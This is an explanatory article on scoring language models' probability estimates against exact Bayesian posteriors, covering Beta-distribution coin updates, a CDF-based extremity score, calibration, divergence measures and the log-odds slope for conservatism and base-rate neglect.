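# Comparing language models' probability estimates with the true Bayesian posterior: measuring extreme and conservative beliefs

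## What does it mean to compare a model's probability with the true posterior?

Comparing a language model's probability estimates with the Bayesian posterior tests how well the model weighs evidence. An experimenter shows the model some evidence, such as a run of coin tosses, and asks how probable something is. The experimenter then calculates the correct answer using Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a belief, and measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one.

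The method works only where someone can calculate the true posterior, which nobody can do for most questions that people put to a language model. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, chose coin tosses because much of the earlier work had looked for Bayesian behaviour in tasks such as question answering, where the true posterior is unknown. The practical interest, however, is in models that help with research or advice and have to revise conclusions as facts come in. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, worry that scientific assistants might overreact to a noisy result or drop a sound hypothesis too early.

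### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A bent coin lands heads at some unknown rate θ between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, an observer with no reason to favour one rate over another can spread belief evenly across all of them. The probabilities the observer holds before seeing the evidence are the prior, and an even spread is a uniform, or flat, prior. The observer then tosses the coin ten times and gets seven heads and three tails.

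The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each possible rate. If the tosses are independent, any particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This probability is about 0.0022 for a coin with a rate of 0.7 and about 0.00098 for a fair coin, so the tosses favour 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of roughly 2.3. They favour 0.7 over 0.2 by a factor of more than 300.

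Bayes' rule multiplies the two together:

posterior(θ) = likelihood(θ) × prior(θ) ÷ probability of the evidence

The divisor is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so *Bayesian Updating with Continuous Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of MIT course notes, also gives a shorter form of the rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The uniform prior here equals 1 everywhere, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Scaled to a total of one, it is 1320 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

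This curve belongs to a family that statisticians call the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), which makes the uniform prior Beta(1, 1) and the posterior after seven heads in ten tosses Beta(8, 4). The family is convenient because updating within it takes no calculus. A prior of Beta(a, b), followed by k heads in n tosses, gives

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

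Updating a Beta prior on a coin's probability of heads means adding the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second. In *Conjugate priors*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) start with a flat prior and observe eight heads and four tails, which gives a Beta(9, 5) posterior. They then use that posterior as the prior for the next batch of tosses. An observer who updates after every toss therefore reaches the same posterior as one who updates once at the end, and the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

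### The centre of the posterior and the next toss

The mean, mode and median of Beta(8, 4) differ. The mean is a/(a + b), here 8/12 or 0.667. The mode, the peak of the curve, is 0.7, the same as the observed share of heads. The median, the rate with half of the probability on either side, has no general formula. *A closed-form approximation for the median of the beta distribution* (Kerman, 2011) proposes (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3), which gives 0.676. The three values differ because the curve has more room below its peak than above it, and the longer lower tail pulls the mean down furthest. The gap narrows with more tosses. Seventy heads in a hundred give a mean of 0.696 and a mode of 0.7.

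The posterior mean, median and mode can each be a sensible answer to the question "What is this coin's rate?" The mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the median minimizes the expected absolute error. The mode is the rate with the highest posterior density.

The question "What is the probability that the next toss lands heads?" is stricter, and only 0.667 is right. If the observer knew the rate, the answer would be θ. Not knowing it, the observer has to average θ over everything that the posterior still allows, giving each value its posterior weight:

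P(next toss is heads) = ∫ θ × posterior(θ) dθ

The right-hand side is the definition of the posterior mean. For a uniform prior it equals (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. This is the same as adding one head and one tail to the observed flips, which pulls the estimate from the raw frequency toward one half. Someone who answers 0.7 has treated the most probable value of the coin's bias as if it were known to be the true one.

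### The cumulative distribution function

A posterior also has a spread, and the cumulative distribution function, usually written F, is a convenient way to describe it. For any value x, F(x) is the share of the distribution at or below x. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the median. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, F is as follows.

| Rate x | F(x) under Beta(8, 4) |
|---|---|
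| 0.5 | 0.113 |
| 0.6 | 0.296 |
| 0.667 (mean) | 0.473 |
| 0.676 (median) | 0.500 |
| 0.7 (mode) | 0.570 |
| 0.8 | 0.839 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 |

The first row means that after these ten tosses, there is still an 11.3% probability that the coin lands heads half the time or less. Subtracting one value of F from another gives the probability of a range. For example, the rate lies between 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.839 − 0.296, or about 54%. F also converts any estimate into a position within the posterior, so a score for a single estimate can be based on it.

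### One correct number, or a whole distribution

The unknown in these experiments can be of two kinds, and the comparison works differently for each.

Suppose the experimenter has two coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time, picks one at random, and again gets seven heads in ten tosses. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The three tails cancel three of the heads, which leaves four factors of 7/3, so the odds are about 29.6 to 1 and the probability that this is the 70% coin is 0.967. This is the single correct answer under Bayes' rule, so 0.9 is too low and 0.99 is too high. In the 1960s, psychologists gave people a version of this task with two bags of poker chips instead of coins. That task inspired the tests of language models in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026).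 In one of these tests, the model must infer which of four types a film viewer belongs to. The correct answer is a list of four probabilities, which the experimenters can compare with the model's list entry by entry.

The bent coin's rate of heads, by contrast, can take any value from 0 to 1, so the correct answer is the whole Beta(8, 4) curve. A model that replies with one number leaves out most of that curve. A coin that has landed heads in its only toss has the posterior Beta(2, 1), whose mean is also 0.667, but Orloff and Bloom calculate only a 75% probability that it favours heads, against 89% for the coin with seven heads in ten. One more tail would lower the mean to 0.5 for the coin tossed once, but only to 0.615 for the coin tossed ten times. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using one head in two tosses and twenty in forty. They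 distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

*OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark on real-world statistics, requires models to reply with a full distribution because a point estimate cannot show whether the model's uncertainty is appropriate. Samanta and colleagues use a single number in their coin test. They ask the model to predict the next flip, read off the probability it assigns to heads, and measure the distance to the posterior mean. They note that they cannot recover the model's full posterior from this number. The comparison is fair because the question about the next flip has one right answer, but it does not show how firmly the model holds the belief.

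### Why this is not a test of calibration

Most work on whether forecasters' probabilities can be trusted, including much of the work on language models, uses a different standard, outcome calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain that a weather forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every figure the forecaster uses. This standard compares probabilities with what happened rather than with the posterior, which reflects what the evidence supported.

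A forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring all the evidence. In Foster and Hart's example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, because it rains on half the days, and so is someone who has noticed the pattern and forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days.

A forecaster can be calibrated without matching the true posterior. Suppose an experimenter draws thousands of coins whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, tosses each coin ten times, and asks three forecasters for the probability that the eleventh toss lands heads. The first always answers with the base rate, 0.5. The second uses only the first toss and answers two thirds after a head and one third after a tail. The third applies Bayes' rule to all ten tosses. All three are calibrated, but for a coin that lands tails on the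 first toss and heads on seven of the ten, they answer 0.5, 0.333 and 0.667, and only the third answer matches the posterior given all ten tosses.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, separates the three coin forecasters. In the long run they score 0.25, 0.222 and 0.181, where lower is better. Foster and Hart show that this score is the sum of the calibration error and a "refinement" term, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. All three forecasters have zero calibration error, so their scores differ only in refinement, which depends on how much of the evidence they used to sort the coins. But even the Brier score is informative only over a long series of outcomes, whereas we can grade a single answer against the posterior before anyone tosses the coin again.

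An unlikely outcome can therefore follow a correct probability. An observer who correctly gives 0.667 for heads will see tails one time in three. An observer who correctly gives 0.967 for the 70% coin will have the other coin about one time in thirty. Filbry and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a model jumps to one hypothesis after a single experiment, happens to be right, and beats the exact Bayesian calculation on that run. Over many runs, such a model will sometimes reject the true hypothesis, and the exact calculation does better on average.

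### True relative to a prior and a likelihood

The "true" posterior is the one that follows from the prior and likelihood the experimenter chose, not the true state of the coin, so "reference posterior" is the more exact name. Filbry and colleagues explain that a rational posterior is well defined only relative to a prior, so they set the prior themselves and have every agent in the experiment start from it.

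The correct probability depends on the choice of prior. After seven heads in ten tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.667 that the next toss lands heads. Orloff and Bloom use two other priors in their exercises. A Beta(5, 5) prior, which suits an observer who expects the coin to be roughly fair, gives a posterior of Beta(12, 8) and a probability of 0.6. A Beta(2, 1) prior, which leans towards heads, gives 0.692. Each answer is exactly right for its prior, so a model that answered 0.6 would be correct under Beta(5, 5) but not under the other two. Whether it is reasonable to expect a uniform prior from a model trained on a great deal of text about ordinary coins is disputed.

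The likelihood also involves assumptions. The Beta update treats the rate of heads as constant, so an early toss counts as much as a late one. Gupta and colleagues also give a version for a coin whose rate may change. It multiplies both Beta parameters by a factor below 1 before adding each new toss, so older tosses count less. With a factor of 0.9 and a uniform prior, seven heads followed by three tails give a mean of 0.576, while three tails followed by seven heads give 0.772. Under the constant-rate assumption, both sequences give 0.667.

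A model can match the reference posterior and still forecast poorly if the posterior's assumptions do not fit the world. Suppose every coin in the experimenter's bag is fair. An observer who starts from a uniform prior and sees seven heads in ten tosses should give the next toss a 0.667 probability of heads, but it will land heads only half the time.

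## How does the posterior's cumulative distribution score a single estimate?

After seven heads in ten tosses, a model that estimates the coin's rate of heads at 0.8 is 0.133 above the posterior mean. Whether that error is large depends on how spread out the posterior is. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the cumulative distribution F(0.8) is 0.839, so 16.1% of the posterior lies above the model's estimate. The estimate is therefore high, but still a plausible value for the true rate.

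The value 0.839 is the estimate's CDF value. The extremity score is this value, subtracted from 1 where necessary so that a score above one half always means the estimate is too far from a chosen reference point and a score below one half means it is too close.

No published experiment on language models appears to use exactly this score. The coin test of Samanta and colleagues, which assumes a uniform prior, comes closest, but it measures only the distance from the posterior mean. The extremity score requires only the counts and the model's probability, so an experimenter could calculate it from data of this kind without running the models again. Its justification comes from statistics, where researchers have long checked forecasts and Bayesian software by finding where a value falls within a distribution.

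### Calculating the score

1. Fix the prior and the likelihood. The running example has a uniform prior and independent tosses at a constant rate.
2. Compute the reference posterior from the evidence. Seven heads in ten tosses give Beta(8, 4).
3. Show the model the same evidence and elicit a point estimate, p.
4. Compute the CDF value, F(p).
5. Choose a reference point r, here one half, and find which side of it the posterior median lies on. If the median is above r, the extremity score is F(p). If the median is below r, the score is 1 − F(p).

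For a coin, anyone can check the fourth step by hand. MaRDI's *DLMF:8.17.E5*, an entry in the formula database of the Mathematical Research Data Initiative, gives an identity that links the Beta distribution to ordinary coin-toss probabilities. With a uniform prior and k heads in n tosses, F(p) equals the probability that a coin with rate p lands heads at least k + 1 times in n + 1 tosses. For p = 0.55 this is the probability of eight or more heads in eleven:

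165 × 0.55⁸ × 0.45³ + 55 × 0.55⁹ × 0.45² + 11 × 0.55¹⁰ × 0.45 + 0.55¹¹ = 0.126 + 0.051 + 0.013 + 0.001 = 0.191

When a posterior has no such formula, the experimenter can draw many values from it and use the share at or below p as the score. With 100 draws, the score moves in steps of 0.01, which is coarse for estimates far out in a tail.

Three heads in ten tosses give the mirror-image posterior, Beta(4, 8). Its median is below one half, so step five reverses the CDF value.

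| Evidence | Estimate p | F(p) | Extremity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.55 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.90 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 3 heads in 10 | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.191 |
| 3 heads in 10 | 0.333 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| 3 heads in 10 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.981 |

The scores match because the share of Beta(a, b) at or below x is one minus the share of Beta(b, a) at or below 1 − x. Fungrim, an online collection of formulas, lists this identity. Without the reversal, a model that always exaggerated would have CDF values near 1 for coins that favour heads and near 0 for coins that favour tails. Their average could be close to one half, which would hide the exaggeration.

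The score is undefined when the posterior median equals r, as it does after five heads in ten tosses. Any estimate other than 0.5 is then too far from one half, and no estimate can be too close. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads from zero to ten is equally likely, so on average one in eleven ten-toss items has no score. An odd number of tosses avoids the problem because it can't produce equal numbers of heads and tails.

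A very low score can also mean that the observer moved in the wrong direction. After seven heads in ten tosses, an observer who ignored the tosses and stayed at 0.5 would score 0.113. An observer who answered 0.4, perhaps after confusing heads with tails, would score 0.029. Experimenters should therefore count the estimates on the wrong side of r separately before they describe a set of low scores as conservative.

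### The score of a correct answer

An observer who reports the posterior median scores exactly 0.5. The mean and the mode are also defensible answers to a question about the coin's rate, and in the running example they score 0.473 and 0.570. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that effective point forecasting requires the forecaster either to know in advance how the forecast will be scored or to be told which feature of the distribution to report, such as its mean or a quantile. The question "What is this coin's rate of heads?" specifies neither a scoring method nor a feature, so an experimenter who asks it has no grounds for calling 0.473 conservative or 0.570 extreme.

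If the question is about the next toss, only the posterior mean is right. There is also a practical reason to report the mean. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) shows that a doctor who is uncertain about a patient's risk gets the best expected result by treating whenever the posterior mean of the risk reaches the treatment threshold. That threshold depends on the harm of needless treatment relative to the benefit of needed treatment. An ideal observer therefore often has good reason to report the mean, and the mean's score of 0.473 differs from one half only because the posterior is lopsided. The experimenter can allow for this by comparing the model's score on each item with the posterior mean's score on the same item.

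Gneiting's analysis also relates the CDF value to the penalties for underestimating and overestimating. Suppose the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, but underestimating the rate is penalized c times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. The best estimate is then the point at which F equals c/(c + 1), which is the median when the penalties are equal. The estimate 0.90, with a CDF value of 0.981, would be best only if underestimates were penalized about 53 times as heavily as overestimates. The estimate 0.55 would be best if overestimates were penalized about 4.2 times as heavily as underestimates. Both answers are hard to justify unless the question gives the model some reason to weigh the two kinds of error so unequally.

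### The probability integral transform

The score is based on the probability integral transform. If a random quantity X has the cumulative distribution function F, then F(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026, *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*). This is true for a continuous X because F(X) is at most 0.3 exactly when X falls in the lowest 30% of its distribution, which happens with probability 0.3, and the same holds for any other share.

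The result applies to a coin's true rate if the experimenter draws that rate from the prior. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, point out that a rate drawn from the prior is, in effect, also a draw from the posterior given the coin's tosses. The rate's position in the posterior is therefore uniformly distributed. For example, among coins that give seven heads in ten tosses, 1.9% have a rate above 0.90.

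Cook and colleagues turned this into a test of software. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data, has the software compute a posterior, and records where the parameter falls in it. Over many repetitions, the positions should spread evenly. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of the manual for the statistical program Stan, expresses the same property in terms of intervals: 80% intervals should contain the true parameter 80% of the time.

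*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the histograms that faulty software produces. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump in the middle, posteriors that are too narrow give a U shape, and posteriors shifted to one side give a slope. These shapes have a different interpretation in a test of a language model, because the posterior is exact and the test checks the model's estimate, whereas a software check uses a known parameter to test the computed posterior. A hump in the middle, which indicates a fault in software, is a good result for a model's point estimates because it means that they lie close to the posterior median.

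A uniform histogram is therefore the wrong target for point estimates. An observer who reported a random draw from the posterior each time would produce one, since the draw has the same distribution as the true rate. The extremity scores would be uniform too, because reversing a uniform quantity leaves it uniform. But these estimates would be less accurate than the posterior mean. After seven heads in ten tosses, the expected squared distance from the true rate is 0.017 for the posterior mean and 0.034 for a random draw. The error doubles because the draw and the true rate vary around the mean equally and independently. An observer who reports the median scores 0.5 every time, so the histogram is a single spike.

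Language models generate answers by sampling, so a model that gave a different number each time it saw the same tosses might, in principle, be drawing from something like the posterior. Its single answers would have scattered scores, while the average of many answers to the same item would approach the posterior mean and score about 0.473. An experimenter therefore has to state whether p is one sampled answer or an average. Samanta and colleagues avoid the issue by reading the probability of heads directly from the model's output probabilities, which do not depend on how randomly the model samples its text.

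Their coin test also differs from the software check by fixing the true rates at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 instead of drawing them from the uniform prior. Under that design, the position of the true rate in the posterior need not be uniform. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Posterior SBC* that the original check covers only parameter values plausible under the prior, and they develop a version conditional on the observed data. The extremity score doesn't have this restriction because it never uses the true rate. An observer who draws from the posterior has uniformly distributed scores, and one who reports the median scores 0.5, whichever coin produced the tosses.

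### Absolute, signed and squared error

The absolute error, |p − posterior mean|, is the simplest alternative. It is in the same units as the estimate, so an average error of ten percentage points is easy to understand. But it does not reflect how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. An estimate of 0.8 is 0.133 from the posterior mean after seven heads in ten tosses, and only 0.104 from it after seventy heads in a hundred, while the extremity score rises from 0.839 to 0.993. The estimate is harder to defend after a hundred tosses, despite its smaller absolute error, because the evidence has almost ruled out a rate as high as 0.8.

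The extremity score is less useful for comparing large errors. After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, estimates of 0.90 and 0.99 both score above 0.9999, although 0.99 is much further from the values that the tosses make plausible. Absolute error distinguishes the two estimates, so there is a good case for reporting both measures.

Absolute error also drops the direction of the mistake, which a signed difference keeps. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) computes a posterior from the priors and likelihoods that each participant reported, then subtracts it from the participant's reported posterior. Human participants answering about a female target overestimated by a median of 1.58 percentage points and a mean of 4.77, so some large errors pulled the mean up. For Claude, answering about a male target, the median difference was 0, yet nearly all its answers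 fell just below a Bayesian figure at the 100% ceiling. Signed differences near a ceiling can thus all have the same direction and still be negligible in size. Measuring extremity also requires flipping the sign when the evidence is against the hypothesis, because an overestimate then understates the evidence instead of exaggerating it.

The CDF score requires a quantity with a continuous range of values. For other quantities, we have to compare probabilities directly. In the task with a 70% coin and a 30% coin, for example, the posterior over the coin's rate puts probability 0.967 on 0.7 and 0.033 on 0.3. F is flat between these two points, so estimates of 0.35 and 0.65 both have a CDF value of 0.033, and every estimate from 0.7 upwards has a value of 1. When checking software, Modrak et al. (2023) handle ties by choosing a position at random among the tied ones. That suits a test based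 on thousands of simulations, but it would make the score of a single estimate largely random.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) studies an unknown of this kind. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, and the model sees six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Each report is right with probability 0.65. The prompt explains how the reports are generated, so the state has an exact posterior probability b, and the paper scores the model's reported probability q by the squared distance (q − b)².

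Suppose the two states are equally probable beforehand, all six reports favour 1, and the reports err independently. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, which gives odds of 41 to 1 and a posterior of 0.976. A model that counts only one report from each source reaches odds of 3.4 to 1 and answers 0.775. This answer is too conservative, but an equally large error in the other direction would have the same squared distance, 0.040. Across the experiment's independent-report cases, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once increased the average squared distance by 0.044 for each model. Both followed the instruction almost exactly.

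Unlike the other measures, squared distance can be used to compare two sets of answers to the same questions even when nobody can calculate the posterior. In the long run, the Brier score equals the average squared distance from the posterior plus a term for the unpredictability of the outcome itself. That term is the same for both sets, so, as Shao and colleagues note, the difference between the two Brier scores estimates which set is closer to the posterior and by how much. It doesn't show the direction of the errors.

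### Measures that need a whole distribution

When a model supplies a complete set of probabilities, an experimenter can compare the whole set with the posterior. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which is also the largest disagreement between the two about the probability of any event. Samanta and colleagues use it for their film-viewer task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weights errors differently. For reference probabilities b and model probabilities q it is

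KL(b ‖ q) = Σ b × ln(b/q)

Both measures are zero when the two sets match, but they can rank the same errors differently. Suppose the posterior over four types is 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and two models give estimates that differ from it.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C | Type D | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Hesitant model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.085 |
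| Overconfident model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.157 |

The total variation distance is the same for both models. The KL divergence is nearly twice as large for the overconfident one, which assigned too little probability to three types that the evidence still allows. If it had assigned zero to any of them, the divergence would be infinite. Filbry and colleagues compute this divergence between the exact posterior and the model's probabilities after each experiment in their scientific-discovery tasks. When the model does not reason, the average becomes large after only a few experiments. A few hypotheses that a model dismissed too early can make such an average large, so it does not by itself measure a typical error.

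The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain use it in a poker experiment to compare Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs with two reference posteriors, one based only on the cards and the other based on both the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only reference, by 0.014. Comparing the two distances identifies which information the model neglected, which the distance from a single reference could not do.

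None of these measures suits a coin test in which the model returns one probability per toss, because many distributions over the coin's rate have the same mean. Samanta and colleagues therefore use absolute error in theirs. The extremity score avoids this problem by taking the spread from the reference posterior, so the model only needs to supply a point estimate.

The score uses the spread of the experimenter's posterior, not the model's, so it does not show how firmly the model holds its answer. Li and colleagues measure this firmness by adding new tosses and comparing how much of the old belief remains with how much the new tosses contribute. For an exact Bayesian observer with a uniform prior, the result is the number of tosses already seen.

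*OpenEstimate* does the reverse of the CDF score: it asks the model for a distribution and locates the true value in it. It uses the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. If a model puts all its probability on one number, the score equals its absolute error, so the measure extends absolute error to whole distributions. A model scores better when its distribution is close to the truth and expresses the right amount of uncertainty.

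### Summarising many estimates

Each score describes a single estimate. To summarize a model's estimates over many items, an experimenter can report the median extremity score and the shares of scores below 0.05 and above 0.95. The median shows the usual direction of error, and the two shares show how often estimates fall in the posterior's lower and upper 5% tails. The remaining estimates, with scores between 0.05 and 0.95, lie inside the posterior's central 90% interval.

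The two tail shares are necessary because a central value can hide large errors. Cook and colleagues found faulty software whose positions clustered near 0 and 1 while their average stayed close to the middle. A language model that badly exaggerated on half the items and barely updated on the other half would produce the same pattern. The two shares should stay separate because adding them would lose the direction of the errors.

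Two ideal observers provide reference points for a model's scores. An observer who reports a random draw from the posterior has a median score of 0.5 and about 5% of scores in each tail, while one who reports the posterior median has the same median score but none in the tails. A model with 20% of its scores above 0.95 therefore has far more in the upper tail than posterior sampling would produce. If its median score is also 0.5, then 50% of its scores are below 0.5 and only 30% are between 0.5 and 0.95, so its remaining estimates are more often too conservative than too extreme.

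Standard tests for uniformity are unsuitable here because they can reject an observer who reports the exact posterior median every time. For example, the test used by Cook and colleagues converts each position to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, sums the squares, and compares the total with what uniform positions would give. This observer's total would be zero, so the test would reject the observer for being too regular.

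Scores from the same coin sequence are not independent evidence about the model. If the model gives an estimate after each of 100 tosses, the posteriors after tosses 40 and 41 both depend on the first 40 tosses. Tesso and Vehtari analyse a related dependence in checks that leave out one observation at a time, and find that tests which assume independence reject less often than they should. With coin sequences, it is safer to summarise each sequence first and treat the number of sequences as the sample size.

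## When is an estimate extreme, and when is it conservative?

Psychologists began calling probability estimates conservative in the 1960s, after experiments with bags of poker chips. In the best-known version, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

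The correct answer is 0.967, because the surplus of four red chips is as strong evidence as the surplus of four heads was with the two coins. Most people answer about 0.7 or 0.8, according to *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, Benjamin's review of research on human judgment. The twelve chips are only an illustration, but in dozens of experiments with real draws, people mostly inferred too little from the evidence.

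In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) called participants conservative because their estimates moved less far from the prior than Bayes' rule required. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, an essay first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) adds that people's changes of opinion were orderly and usually proportional to the Bayesian ones, but too small. People needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have changed them.

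### The log-odds slope

The extremity score cannot grade an answer to the chip question, because a single hypothesis has one correct probability, with no distribution of plausible values around it. A different measure, the log-odds slope, works here. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at one half, positive above it and negative below it. On this scale Bayes' rule is addition:

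posterior log odds = prior log odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative. Each red chip therefore adds ln(7/3), or 0.847, and each blue chip subtracts the same amount. The slope is the distance that the reported belief moved, divided by the distance it should have moved:

slope = (reported log odds − prior log odds) ÷ (posterior log odds − prior log odds)

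The prior in the chip task is one half, so its log odds are zero. A report of 0.75 has log odds of 1.099, and the correct answer has log odds of 3.389, so the slope is 1.099/3.389, or about 0.32.

| Report | Log odds | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.41 |
| 0.967 (correct) | 3.389 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 1.36 |

A slope below 1 means that the belief moved too little, and a slope above 1 means that it moved too much. After a surplus of four red chips, someone who answers 0.7 has moved only as far as one red chip would justify, and someone who answers 0.8 has moved as far as about 1.6 would justify. The first person needed four chips to move as far as one justifies, and the second needed about two and a half, both of which are within Edwards's range.

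Conservatism can also be measured on the probability scale. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instructed language models to imitate several kinds of human decision-maker, including one whose belief is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior. A weight of about 0.47 on the prior would produce the answer 0.75. But this weight changes with the amount of evidence, even for someone who discounts every chip by the same factor. With a constant log-odds slope of 0.32, that person moves 34% of the way from the prior to the posterior probability after one red chip, 53% after a surplus of four and 88% after a surplus of ten.

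The slope is undefined when the evidence is neutral and unstable when the evidence is nearly neutral. If the correct answer is 0.52, a report of 0.55 has a slope of 2.5, although the error is only three percentage points. A report of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log odds. A negative slope means that the belief moved in the wrong direction, so experimenters should count such answers separately, as with the extremity score.

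### Separating the prior from the evidence

When the prior is one half, its log odds are zero, and a slope other than 1 reflects only how the person weighed the evidence. With any other prior, the person may also have misweighed the prior. The economist David Grether separated the two errors in 1980 with a regression, which Benjamin writes in a form equivalent to

ln(reported odds) = c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

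An experimenter varies the prior and the evidence across many questions and finds the values of c and d that best fit the answers. For an exact Bayesian, both values are 1. If c is below 1, the person infers too little from the evidence, and if it is above 1, they infer too much. If d is below 1, they give too little weight to prior probabilities, which is called base-rate neglect.

In a well-known example, a taxi is involved in a hit-and-run accident. Of the city's taxis, 85% are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was green. The prior odds of green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the taxi was green is 0.41. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to high-school graduates, only about 10% came close to that answer. The most common answer, from 36% of them, was 0.80, the answer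 given by c = 1 and d = 0.

Benjamin pooled the results of many chip-style experiments. With equal priors, the fitted value of c was 0.20 across 147 problems from 14 papers, and 0.38 in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. The typical error depends heavily on the number of chips. For problems with a single chip, the average ratio of reported to correct log odds was 0.70. In seven papers with unequal priors, d was 0.60. People therefore gave too little weight to both the evidence and the prior, so finding one of these errors does not rule out the other.

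A single answer cannot separate the weight people give the prior from the weight they give the evidence. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report that includes a manuscript written with Dale Griffin, describes an experiment with a spun coin that favours either heads or tails by 3 to 2. When the prior probability that the coin favoured heads was one third and nine of ten spins came up heads, the correct answer was 0.93 and the students' median answer was 0.90. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reanalysed these data. If the students weighed the spins correctly, their answer implies that the weight on the prior, d, was 1.5, so they overused the prior. But when the prior was one half, the median answer after nine heads was also 0.90. The prior seems to have made no difference, which would make d 0.

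### The choice of reference point

Whether an estimate is extreme or conservative depends on the reference point. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.9, and new evidence favours the alternative by 3 to 1. The odds fall from 9 to 3, so the posterior is 0.75. An estimate of 0.6 is conservative relative to one half, because it is closer to one half than the posterior is, but extreme relative to the prior, because it is further from 0.9 than the posterior is.

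| Report | Relative to one half | Relative to the prior of 0.9 | Log-odds slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Conservative | Extreme | 1.63 |
| 0.75 | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | Extreme | Conservative | 0.42 |

Researchers on human judgment have used both the prior and one half as reference points. Phillips and Edwards measured conservatism from the prior. Tversky and Griffin called people overconfident when their judgments were closer to 0 or 1 than they should be, which for a single hypothesis means farther from one half. The two definitions agree in the chip task because its prior is one half, but they can disagree when the prior is not one half.

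Base-rate neglect commonly produces this disagreement. In the example above, someone who weighs the new evidence correctly but uses a d of 0.68 will answer 0.6. Benjamin and colleagues give a medical example in which 5% of the people tested have a disease and the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. The correct probability of disease is 32% after a positive result and 0.6% after a negative one. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 90% and 10%. This person overreacts to a positive result, but 86% of results are negative, and after those the person is too unsure that the patient is healthy, raising the estimated probability of disease from 5% to 10% when it should fall.

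For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Both are 0.012 in the medical example. The person who ignores the base rate changes their belief too much. Their expected squared change is 0.103, more than eight times the Bayesian's, and their uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.09.

Tversky and Griffin told students that a coin had a 0.9 prior probability of favouring heads, then showed them five heads in ten spins. The students' median answer was 0.60. Five heads and five tails are neutral evidence here, so the answer should have stayed at 0.90. An experimenter who measured extremity only by distance from 0.5 would call these students cautious and miss that they had lowered their estimates in response to neutral evidence. The log-odds slope is also undefined, because Bayes' rule requires no change.

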